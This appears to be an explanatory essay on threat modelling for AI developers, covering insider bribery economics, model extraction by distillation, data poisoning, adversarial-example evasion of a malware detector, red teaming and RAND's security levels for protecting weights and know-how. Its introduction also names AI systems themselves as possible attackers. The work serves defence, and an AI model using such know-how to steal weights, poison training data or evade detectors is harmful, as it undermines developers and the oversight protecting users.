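# Realistic and missing attackers in threat models of AI systems

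## What a threat model is and where attackers enter it

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, and what those attackers can know and do. Security engineers write one before they design safeguards, so that each safeguard addresses a specific threat. Software companies write threat models for their products, and standards bodies write them for web technologies. Companies that build large AI systems need them too, because a trained model is expensive to make but cheap to copy.

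Most problems with threat models come from the choice of attackers. The writer may prepare for attackers who will never come, or overlook potential attackers who already have access, such as employees, executives, partner firms, or even the AI systems themselves.

"Threat model" can mean a document or the activity that produces it. Adam Shostack draws this distinction in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, a column from his time on Microsoft's secure-development team. Someone who asks "What's your threat model?" wants the requirements, while someone who asks "Have you threat modeled that component?" wants an analysis of a design. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, offers four questions for the activity. They ask what the team is building, how it could fail or be abused, how the team will respond, and whether the analysis was good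 enough. Attackers enter at the second question, after the analyst has drawn the system and placed some people inside it and others outside.

Specifying the attacker also makes a security claim testable. For example, a tester can try to break the claim "No employee acting alone can copy our model." The claim "Our model is secure" is too easy to refute, since a rich and patient enough attacker could probably steal the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who test defences of machine-learning models, argues that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

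### The basic terms

Suppose a criminal group wants to sell copies of an AI company's best model. The group pays an engineer at the company to copy the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, onto a drive. The engineer can do this because the company's storage system lets an employee export the weights without anyone else's approval.

The weights are the asset, a thing of value that needs protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists "machine learning models and training data" among its examples, alongside credit card data and military secrets. The threat is the possible harmful event, here criminals getting a working copy of the weights. The threat actor, or attacker, is the group, which acts on purpose. The attack vector is the route to the asset, here a bribe. IBM's *What is an attack vector?* calls it a "pathway or method". The vulnerability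 is the weakness that lets the route work, here the one-person export.

The attacker, the vector and the vulnerability can change independently. If the company starts to require two approvals for an export, the vulnerability is gone, but the group remains and can try another vector, such as breaking into the cloud firm that runs the model. Before that change, an angry engineer whom nobody had bribed could have exploited the same vulnerability.

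Accidents are dangers too, but they have no attacker. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threat alongside hostile attack. It gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could be caused by a threat actor (an outside attacker or a malicious administrator) or by a mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

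The bribed engineer is harder to classify. The criminals use the engineer as a vector, but to the company the engineer is also an attacker, with a motive (money) and perhaps other buyers. IBM lists insider threats among its examples of attack vectors, and so does *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for protecting AI companies against the most powerful states. An analyst who treats the engineer only as a vector will ask which outsider might recruit such a person, and may never ask what the engineer would do without being recruited.

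### Intent, capability and access

An analyst can ask three things about any possible attacker: whether they want to attack (intent), whether they are able to (capability), and whether they can get at the target (access). The most exact version comes from the study of insiders, people to whom an organisation has given access to its systems, premises or information. *Risk assessment for personnel security* (2009), from CPNI, then the UK's protective security authority, breaks the likelihood of an insider attack into intent, capability and opportunity. Intent is the insider's determination, and capability is the skill, knowledge and resources to succeed. Opportunity combines the access that comes with the insider's job and the organisation's own vulnerability. *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, from CPNI's successor, NPSA, teaches much the same scheme, in which a deliberate insider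 event needs capability, opportunity and motivation all at once.

NIST judges attackers by intent, capability and targeting, but does not list access as a separate criterion. Targeting, meaning whom the attacker has singled out, is useful for assessing outsiders, who choose among many victims. It helps little with employees, because their most likely victim is their own employer and their access is what makes them dangerous.

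The answers to the three questions can change, so a "no" to one of them may not hold later. NPSA warns that a strongly motivated person may seek out capability or create an opportunity. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for similar behavior in attackers generally, who respond to a safeguard by waiting, picking a softer target, adding resources or changing method.

Machine-learning researchers use a different trio: knowledge, capability and goal. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), knowledge is what the attacker knows about or can access, which may include the model's parameters (also called weights). Capability is what the attacker can alter. The goal is to damage confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has corrupted anything) or availability (the system works when people need it). Copying a model without consent is an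 attack on confidentiality.

The word "capability" can mislead here because it has two meanings. In the CPNI guide, a capable attacker has skill and resources. What machine-learning researchers call knowledge and capability is closer to what a personnel officer would call access. For example, a teenager with permission to edit the training data has a serious capability that a well-funded spy agency without that permission lacks.

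The machine-learning trio also leaves out who the attacker is. *SoK* (2026), a study of attackers who collude against machine-learning systems, adds this back as a *role*. An attacker may be a data, code or service provider, a client, or the model's trainer or owner, who would be the defender in most threat models. The notation lets an analyst merge the descriptions of two attackers, such as a data provider and a client, to see what they could do together.

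These answers describe a hypothetical attacker, however carefully an analyst fills them in. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of inputs built to fool image classifiers, treats whether that attacker resembles any real one as a separate issue.

### Starting from the system, the assets or the attacker

Shostack compares the three main methods of threat modelling to a householder worrying about the fences and windows, about the jewellery, or about burglars.

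An analyst who starts from the system draws a diagram of its parts and the data that flows between them, and marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between areas that deserve different levels of trust. The analyst then goes through each part with a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, which was developed at Microsoft and is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The examples below illustrate these threats for an AI company.

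| Category | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | Logs in with a researcher's stolen password |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | Slips altered documents into the training data |
| Repudiation | Does something and then denies it | Exports a file and wipes the log entry |
| Information disclosure | Exposes information to people with no right to it | Copies the weights |
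| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads a system | Floods the public service until customers cannot reach the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that nobody granted | Turns an ordinary staff account into an administrator's |

The STRIDE checklist helps beginners, who would otherwise forget whole categories of threats. But Microsoft warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker, and tells teams to challenge their assumptions. One of Microsoft's sample assumptions is that all users who have logged in properly mean well. A team that doesn't question this assumption can work through every row of the table and still leave malicious insiders out of its threat model.

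One way to build a threat model is to start from assets: list what is valuable, then ask how someone might read it, change it or deny its owner the use of it. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a NIST draft, builds the whole exercise around selected data within a system. The blog Shostack + Friends (2014) held that asset lists become less useful the closer one works to the code. A reader objected that in a bank or a healthcare company, they involve more of the organisation and make it easier to connect a threat to a business loss. An AI developer seems closer to the bank, since so much of its value is in a few files. This method identifies attackers by asking who would want each listed asset, so it doesn't consider who would want an asset that nobody listed.

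One way to build a threat model is to name the attackers first, then work from their abilities to their likely methods. Shostack thinks this works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine and badly against a loose group of anonymous hackers. He also doubts that most people can learn to think like an attacker on demand, and suggests that those who start with attackers use a small, standard set of written attacker profiles. In practice, the choice of starting point often depends on the job. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches*, the company's engineers concentrate on protecting the system, while its penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, also study the attacker.

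NIST advises using more than one method, because the starting point can bias the result and leave some risks unidentified. It gives the example of an assessment that starts from threats and is then repeated starting from assets. A second pass matters most when a threat model starts from a list of attackers, because any attacker missing from the list stays missing unless that pass adds them.

### What an AI developer has to protect

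The weights come first, because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The training data matters both to people who want to read it and to people who want to *poison* it by planting material that changes what the model learns. Algorithmic know-how is the research and code that would let a rival build something comparable, and much of it is in employees' heads. The safeguards, meaning the filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can do, are also an asset. An attacker who can read them learns how to get round them, and one who can edit them can switch them off. The model's behaviour matters too, because customers and staff rely on it.

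A system's behaviour is the easiest asset to forget. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* lists users' trust and the integrity of an AI agent's actions as assets, and warns that teams often under-protect such abstract assets even though failures there do the most lasting damage.

Thiergart and colleagues divide what needs protecting slightly differently, into models, research and software, inputs, and outputs. Outputs need protecting because a rival can *distil* a model, training a cheaper imitation on its answers. In their draft, the construction rules for a secure building depend on whether the threat model covers only theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage and theft of algorithms. One of their central measures, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, would greatly slow a thief but would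 not stop an engineer from planting a small change in the model's behaviour, since that involves taking nothing out.

### Thieves, saboteurs and misusers

The attackers described so far target the developer by stealing its model or tampering with it. Another group, misusers, leave the developer's systems alone and use the model to harm someone else, for instance by planning a cyberattack or seeking help with a biological weapon. They may have lawful access to the model as customers or downloaders. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers' assessments before release routinely leave their assumptions about misusers unstated. Zhang proposes describing each misuser by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The list reasonably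 omits access, since misusers can already use the model.

How much a developer can do about misusers depends on how it releases the model. While it runs the model on machines it controls, it can monitor use, tighten filters and close accounts. Zhang points out that once the developer publishes the weights, downloaders can remove the safeguards in private and nobody can recall the copies. The developer can then no longer decide who gets the model, and the useful question is how much more harm a given person could do with it than without it.

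Some people are hard to classify as thieves or misusers. A customer who opens an ordinary paid account and harvests millions of answers to train an imitation has lawful access but is taking an asset, and so counts as a thief. A gang that steals weights to run the model without its filters is both, though a defence against the theft would also prevent the misuse. A user who trusts a wrong answer and hurts someone is not an attacker of either kind. Microsoft calls that accidental misuse, and better design would address it more effectively than adding a threat actor to the threat model.

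### An invented developer

ExampleCo is a fictional AI developer. Of its 900 staff, 60 have access to the weights of its best model. It runs the model on computers rented from three cloud hosts and sells customers access over the internet without publishing the weights. Two outside evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities before each release, with fuller access than any customer gets. One contractor works on ExampleCo's systems.

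The answers to the three questions differ across the groups around ExampleCo. A foreign intelligence service probably has the intent and the capability but lacks access. Each of the 60 has access and, since copying a file takes little skill, most of the capability, but ExampleCo does not know their intent. The other 840 cannot open the weights, but some of them prepare training data or know parts of the method. A customer can reach only the model's behaviour. Administrators at the cloud hosts may control the machines that hold the weights. If ExampleCo's analyst builds the list of insiders from the staff directory, it will have 900 names but omit everyone at the hosts, the evaluators and the contractor.

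## What makes an attacker realistic

ExampleCo's analyst has a list of the groups around the company and must decide which to prepare for. The usual advice is to prepare for realistic attackers, but people use "realistic" in three senses, and each would lead the analyst to choose different groups.

An *observed* attacker is of a kind that has already carried out such attacks. A *plausible* attacker has a motive and the means, whether or not anyone has caught one. A *worst-case* attacker is the strongest one the facts about the system allow. Worst-case planning would assume, for instance, that an administrator at one of ExampleCo's cloud hosts is hostile and skilled.

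For ExampleCo, customers who open false accounts to harvest the model's answers are observed attackers, since other AI companies have reported them. A criminal group that bribes an engineer is plausible. A foreign intelligence service with an agent at each of the three cloud hosts is close to the worst case. When someone calls an attacker unrealistic, it helps to ask whether they mean that nobody has done this, that nobody would bother, or that the system makes it impossible, because the first two claims are much weaker than the third.

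### When an attack pays

Plausibility needs some kind of test, and the usual one comes from economics. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* starts from the premise that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and attack only when they expect to come out ahead. With the risk of punishment included, an attack pays when

p × G > C + q × F

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *C* the cost of trying, *q* the chance of getting caught and *F* the penalty.

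Suppose ExampleCo lets any of the 60 people with access export the weights without a second approval, and a buyer would pay $10 million for a copy. The table shows four decisions, with made-up figures in millions of dollars. The engineer's penalty covers prison and a lost career.

| Decision | p | G | C | q | F | p × G | C + q × F | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group breaks in over the internet | 10% | 10 | 1.5 | 5% | 4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | No |
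| Engineer steals the weights and looks for a buyer | 10% | 10 | 0.01 | 40% | 5 | 1.0 | 2.01 | No |
| Group bribes the engineer with $3 million | 50% | 10 | 3.3 | 25% | 4 | 5.0 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Engineer takes the $3 million in advance | 100% | 3 | 0.01 | 40% | 5 | 3.0 | 2.01 | Yes |

Neither the group nor the engineer can profit alone, because making money requires both the engineer's access and the group's buyers. An analyst who tests them one at a time will therefore rule out both. But they can both profit by working together, since the engineer should accept anything above $2.01 million and the group can afford up to $3.7 million (its expected gain of $5 million, less $1 million for the risk of getting caught and $0.3 million in other costs).

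Now suppose ExampleCo requires two people to approve every export. The group has to bribe two engineers, which costs at least $4.02 million, more than it can afford. The rule makes the bribe unprofitable without making anyone at ExampleCo more honest. But if a better model raises the price of the weights to $12 million, the group can afford to spend $4.7 million on bribes, and the bribe becomes profitable again.

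An attack that would benefit the attacker may still never happen, because the attacker can reach the same goal with less money or effort. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, make this central to their advice on threat modelling. They criticise researchers for usually measuring the money and effort an attack takes by the number of queries sent to the model. In a 2021 contest to slip phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, and a query count leaves out that labour. Of the 88 research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

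Defenders can make a similar calculation. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask when a company should pay for a *robust* model, one trained to resist inputs altered to fool it. Robust models usually make more ordinary mistakes. Suppose every hostile input fools the normal model, hostile inputs do no special harm to the robust one, and all errors are equally bad. Then the robust model is worth having only if the accuracy it gives up is less than the normal model's accuracy times the share of inputs that are hostile. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are hostile, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. This calculation leaves out the cost of training, which can be 100 to over 1,000 times higher for the robust model.

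The answer depends heavily on the assumed costs. If an error caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the same calculation allows a loss of almost nine percentage points instead of one. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference in cost can be large. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

### Where the test fails

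Some attackers don't want money. An engineer who believes that powerful models should belong to everyone might publish the weights without being paid. An analyst can still fit this engineer into the cost-benefit formula by assigning that belief a value of, say, $5 million, but can only infer the figure from what the engineer did.

Coercion can work without a bribe or any other gain for the engineer. If somebody threatens the engineer's family, the engineer weighs the $2 million risk of getting caught against the consequences of refusing. A well-paid, contented employee is therefore no less vulnerable to this than a resentful one.

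Attackers also misjudge their odds. The engineer who steals alone has a 40% chance of getting caught. If the engineer thinks the chance is 10%, the theft seems to cost $0.51 million against an expected gain of $1 million, so the engineer goes ahead, even though the theft actually loses about $1 million on average. The formula should therefore use the attacker's beliefs, which the analyst usually doesn't know. The defender can also deter some thefts by convincing staff that ExampleCo watches exports closely, even if the monitoring is mediocre.

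The test is therefore more useful for adding attackers to a list than for removing them. If an ordinary greedy person would profit from an attack, the analyst should expect someone to try it. Even if they wouldn't, the analyst still has to consider people who are committed, frightened or overconfident.

### Did researchers prepare for the wrong attackers?

Much of the evidence on what makes an attacker realistic comes from research on *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model produce a wrong output. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained early that papers proposing defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern.

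The standard academic attack uses the model's *gradient*, which shows which small changes to an input will push the model furthest towards a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved such an attack. They then asked a security company for data from its working phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and sent them to human experts. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion tricks that had been around for decades.

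This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that no attacker uses gradients. The sample comes from one company and one month, and it includes only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, so it would miss any page good enough for the detector to confidently pass. At the end of their talk, the researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

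*Towards more Practical Threat Models* approached the problem from the defenders' side, with a 2023 survey of 271 people who build AI systems in industry. It asked what outsiders could actually reach, and compared the answers with what published attacks assume. All six attacks it examined were possible somewhere, but research was often too generous to the attacker:

- **Weights and inputs.** The strongest attacks on classifiers need access to both. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders that much. Without the weights, the figure rose to 34.6%.
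- **Training data.** Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. At most about 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. Most of the others who answered took either less or a good deal more.
- **Queries.** Most of the 40 papers on copying a model needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. About 12% of respondents had a limit in that range. It was more common to allow no queries, fewer than 100, or as many as the customer liked.

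The survey relies on what practitioners know about their own systems, so the real exposure may be higher. Nearly half of the respondents took a model from someone else and trained it further, and an attacker could exploit that model without touching the respondents' data. A bigger limitation for ExampleCo is that these figures describe only access by third parties, so a company whose data-labelling staff can change every training record would still count as closed.

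Raff and colleagues reviewed eight attacks that others had presented as practical or real. Six were the work of academics or of people who had reported a flaw to the vendor. Some made little sense for a criminal. For example, a printed pattern worn on a hat defeats face recognition but also makes it obvious to any human observer that the wearer is hiding something. In the clearest case of real crime, thieves defrauded a Chinese government tax office by using stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a face check, and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues thought fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of it.

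They also doubted that attackers with full knowledge of a model matter much in practice, because these attackers have easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could alter the patient's record instead.

### How the picture changed in 2025 and 2026

Raff and colleagues' judgement that stealing a model by querying it is unrealistic now looks wrong. They argued that a thief could more easily build a model and would always lag behind the original. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of harvesting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three had responded publicly at the time of publication. Google's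 *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) described frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world. One campaign against its Gemini model used more than 100,000 prompts, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*.

The 2025 version of Raff and colleagues' paper limits its ratings to the average company, and a company with a small translation model may still have little to fear. But a leading AI developer's rivals can use its answers to improve models they are already training, which is worthwhile even if they don't overtake it. Some academic papers allowed an attacker 100,000 queries, which seemed too generous in 2023 but was far too low for this case. The attack used roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a limit on each customer might not have stopped it either.

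Gradient attacks can also be realistic. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) studies how Gmail screens attachments. Gmail uses a small model called Magika to identify each file's type and send the file to the right specialised scanner. Fooling Magika was easier than fooling the scanner, which takes laborious work on the malware itself, because Google had published the model and Gmail ran the same weights. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika 90% of the time, and a test done with Gmail's permission showed that such files could get through the whole system. Google has since deployed a defended version, and a well-resourced attacker now needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

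Here anyone with an internet connection could be the worst-case attacker, with complete knowledge of the model. Nasr and colleagues had no evidence that criminals had used the method, and agreed that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest option. But the easiest option can change when a company publishes a component or blocks a simpler attack.

For most attacks, the older picture seems to hold. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on models. They drew on 23 experts, but for this claim they cite Apruzzese and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Grosse and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as new evidence. They still recommend preparing for the rarer attacks, which could do serious damage, especially when the target is an AI agent that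 can act on other systems.

### Threat intelligence and incident databases

Analysts use *threat intelligence*, the collection and sharing of information about attackers and their methods, and databases of past incidents to find out which attackers are active. Both are useful for showing that a type of attack happens, but much less useful for showing that it doesn't.

The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 separate incidents in March 2026, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It covers harms of every kind, including a pedestrian's death caused by a self-driving car and a stock-market crash set off by a trading algorithm. Contributors can record optional details such as the attacker's intent, but most entries lack them. Apruzzese and colleagues found no gradient attacks in the database,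 but it would rarely have recorded the method of an attack. Krawczyk and colleagues add that many attacks go unreported or come to light only after a system is in use.

Reports from security companies have a different bias, since each company has the best view of its own services. In its February summary, Google said it had not observed direct attacks on leading models by state-backed hacking groups. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the group's own research, Gemini, and investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. None of these sources would reveal a bribed engineer at a company that never called Mandiant. AI companies also have a commercial interest in publicising rivals who copy their models, and probably much less in publicising thefts by their own staff.

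Ranking threats by the number of papers about them is also misleading, because the counts mostly reflect what researchers find interesting. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, separates attacks seen in the wild from those shown only in test environments and those that are purely theoretical. It warns that its totals reflect what researchers have written about, and that several attacks may come from a single source.

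### Red teams that skip the attacker

A company can also learn about attackers by imitating them with a *red team*, which simulates an attack so that the defenders can find their weaknesses before a real attacker does. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that red teams for AI systems often don't imitate a realistic adversary, although that is supposed to be their purpose.

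One review covered 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about traditional cybersecurity red teams. All the AI papers described exploiting an AI component, but none reported planning the engagement beforehand, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting the ordinary software around the model. The cybersecurity papers covered those stages better, but none described exploiting an AI component. Real attackers go for whichever part of the system is weakest. A team that spends a month trying to make ExampleCo's model misbehave doesn't learn whether a phishing email to someone at the company would be quicker.

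Sinha and colleagues want the two kinds of team to merge. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI systems differ so much from ordinary software that cybersecurity methods would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. That is a fair worry about procedures but a less convincing reason to leave out the attacker, since someone trying to steal the weights will use any flaw that helps, whether it is in the model or in ordinary software. The evidence comes from published papers, though, and companies may do more thorough work that they don't publish.

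### The argument for planning only against observed attackers

Few researchers defend this position outright, but it is a natural one for a busy security department. Apruzzese and colleagues report that practitioners have not made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority, because the attackers they actually meet use simple tactics. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A security budget is limited, so money spent on one threat is unavailable for others.
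2. The money should go where it prevents the most expected loss, meaning the likelihood of an attack times the damage.
3. The record of past attacks is the best evidence of likelihood.
4. If a kind of attacker never appears in the record, an attack by that kind is unlikely.
5. So the company should plan only for attackers who appear in the record.

The points about budgets and expected loss are hard to dispute, and the record is good evidence, often better than what people imagine in a meeting. But absence from the record suggests that an attacker is unlikely only if the record would have included them, and the databases above often miss some kinds of attacker.

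Even an unlikely attack can be worth defending against if the loss would be large. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, while a 50% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $500,000. Raff and colleagues are sceptical of exotic attacks, but they advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to treat adversarial attacks as a serious risk now. They advise other companies to plan for them in the long term, because as ordinary security improves, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort.

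### The worst-case reply

People who favour worst-case planning start from the order of events:

1. The defender builds first, and the attacker can study the defence before choosing a method.
2. Nobody can list the methods that attackers will invent later.
3. A defence that stops the strongest attacker also stops weaker ones.
4. So the company should design for the strongest attacker the facts allow.

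*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) supports the first two points. It tested nine defences published at a leading conference, all meant to stop adversarial examples, and got around seven. Some had worked only by confusing the standard attacks, and failed once researchers wrote new ones. The paper concluded that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

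The dispute came up again over a defence called Sabre, whose creators told critics that gradient-free attacks were out of scope. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it, so an attacker with full knowledge can do everything a less informed one can.

A threat model can reasonably assume an attacker who knows more than a real one would, if the two differ only in how much they know. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, do this for network intrusion detectors. They call it highly unrealistic for an intruder to have the detector's weights, but assume it anyway because a design that survives under that assumption should do better in practice.

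Planning for the strongest attacker fails when attackers differ in kind. An administrator who can switch off the detector doesn't need the model's weights or any mathematics, and making the detector resistant to clever inputs won't help. There is no single way to rank this administrator against a skilled attacker who lacks that access. Worst-case planning can also require unlimited spending. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so a planner has to set a limit, which requires judging which attackers are plausible.

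### Hidden attacks and attackers who adapt

Past incidents are the least reliable guide to future attacks when attacks go undetected. Stealing weights leaves the originals in place, so the victim may notice nothing. Suppose ExampleCo thinks there was a 10% chance that someone copied its weights last year, and its monitoring would catch 30% of such thefts. After a year without an alarm, the chance that a theft took place falls only to about 7%. If the monitoring would catch 90%, it falls to about 1%. A lack of known attacks is therefore weak evidence without an estimate of how likely the company was to detect one.

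Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but that an attacker who plants a compromise gradually may go unnoticed for longer. The evidence may be gone by the time anyone discovers the attack.

Worst-case planning avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the record, but it doesn't help ExampleCo decide whether to spend its next dollar on the cloud hosts or on its own staff. A sensible compromise is to ask whether the company could recover from an attack after discovering it. ExampleCo can close false accounts once it notices them, so evidence can guide its spending on that threat. It can't recall stolen weights, so it should protect them even against attackers it has never seen.

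Undisclosed attacks are a different problem because somebody knows about them. Apruzzese and colleagues learned what real phishing pages looked like only because a security company shared its data. ExampleCo's analyst could likewise ask other developers, its cloud hosts and government agencies what they have seen but not published. Their answers would considerably improve planning based on recorded attacks, but would still miss attacks that no victim has noticed.

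Attackers who adapt cause trouble for both approaches. The record shows how people attacked earlier defences, so once ExampleCo requires two approvals, past cases in which one engineer was bribed are little help in predicting the group's next move. If the group then bribes an administrator at a cloud host, a worst-case planner who had pictured only a brilliant hacker would miss it too. The analyst should therefore repeat the cost-benefit test after every new safeguard and include the people whom that safeguard doesn't cover.

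## Ranking attackers by what they can do

ExampleCo's analyst now has a list of plausible attackers, from a bored teenager to a foreign intelligence service. A defence that stops the teenager may not slow the agency down, so the analyst needs a way to rank them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, proposes a scale with five levels of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

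| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers, or better ones attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Lone professionals, or capable groups on low-priority targets |
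| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
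| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state help | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise |

The levels rank operations, so one organisation can operate at several levels. A skilled criminal gang that sends the same malicious email to a million addresses is running an OC1 or OC2 operation. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. Whether ExampleCo faces an OC4 or OC5 operation therefore depends less on which state is interested than on how badly that state wants this particular model.

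The budgets cover only the operation itself. An OC4 budget of $10 million for 100 people comes to $100,000 each for the year, which would barely pay their salaries. Anything else the attackers need comes from earlier investment. A state that has already paid to find a flaw in widely used software can use it against ExampleCo for very little. RAND warns against judging a state by what the attack would cost someone starting from nothing, and the same warning applies when estimating *C*, the cost of trying, in the cost-benefit test.

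### Matching defences to attackers

RAND paired the scale with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to protect against the operational capacity with the same number. To decide what each level required, RAND listed 38 attack vectors for stealing weights and asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each kind of operation against an average technology company with only basic security. It assigned the measures against each vector to the level matching the least capable operation that scored above 1. For example, if a vector scored above 1 for OC2 but not for OC1, the measures against it went into SL2. RAND then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher only for states, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore those eight.

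The levels are cumulative, and each costs a good deal more than the last:

- **SL1** is mostly what a company gets by using modern software and a reputable cloud provider.
- **SL2** keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and brings in outsiders to test the defences.
- **SL3** lets authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and requires two independent layers of security.
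- **SL4** adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers.
- **SL5** keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving customers, and requires eight independent layers.

RAND is less confident that systems at the higher levels can stop the attackers they are meant to stop. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, which was set up to work out what SL5 would require in practice.

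The experts largely agreed about the lower levels and disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, well below ExampleCo's 60, and others called this unnecessary or impractical. Better evidence may be slow to arrive, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

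Each score is also for a single attempt. If an OC2 operation has a 1% chance of success and ExampleCo faces 100 independent ones in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. An analyst therefore has to know how many such attackers there are before treating a low score as safe.

### From weights to know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a second RAND report, applies the same five kinds of attacker to algorithmic know-how, or "insights". Insights are worth stealing because they substitute for computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a stolen method can be used to build others.

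A company can keep its weights in a few well-guarded places, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. A researcher can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors, including six specific to know-how. These six include former employees, people who coax information out of staff, and *shoulder surfing*, which means reading someone's screen or papers in passing.

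The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each build on the measures for protecting weights at the same level. The main addition is *compartmentalisation*, splitting knowledge up so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, staff informally share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of who may enter each. At ISL4, the company separates the compartments with encryption, so that an employee planted by a foreign state should reach only one. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This level also restricts travel and includes living quarters on site.

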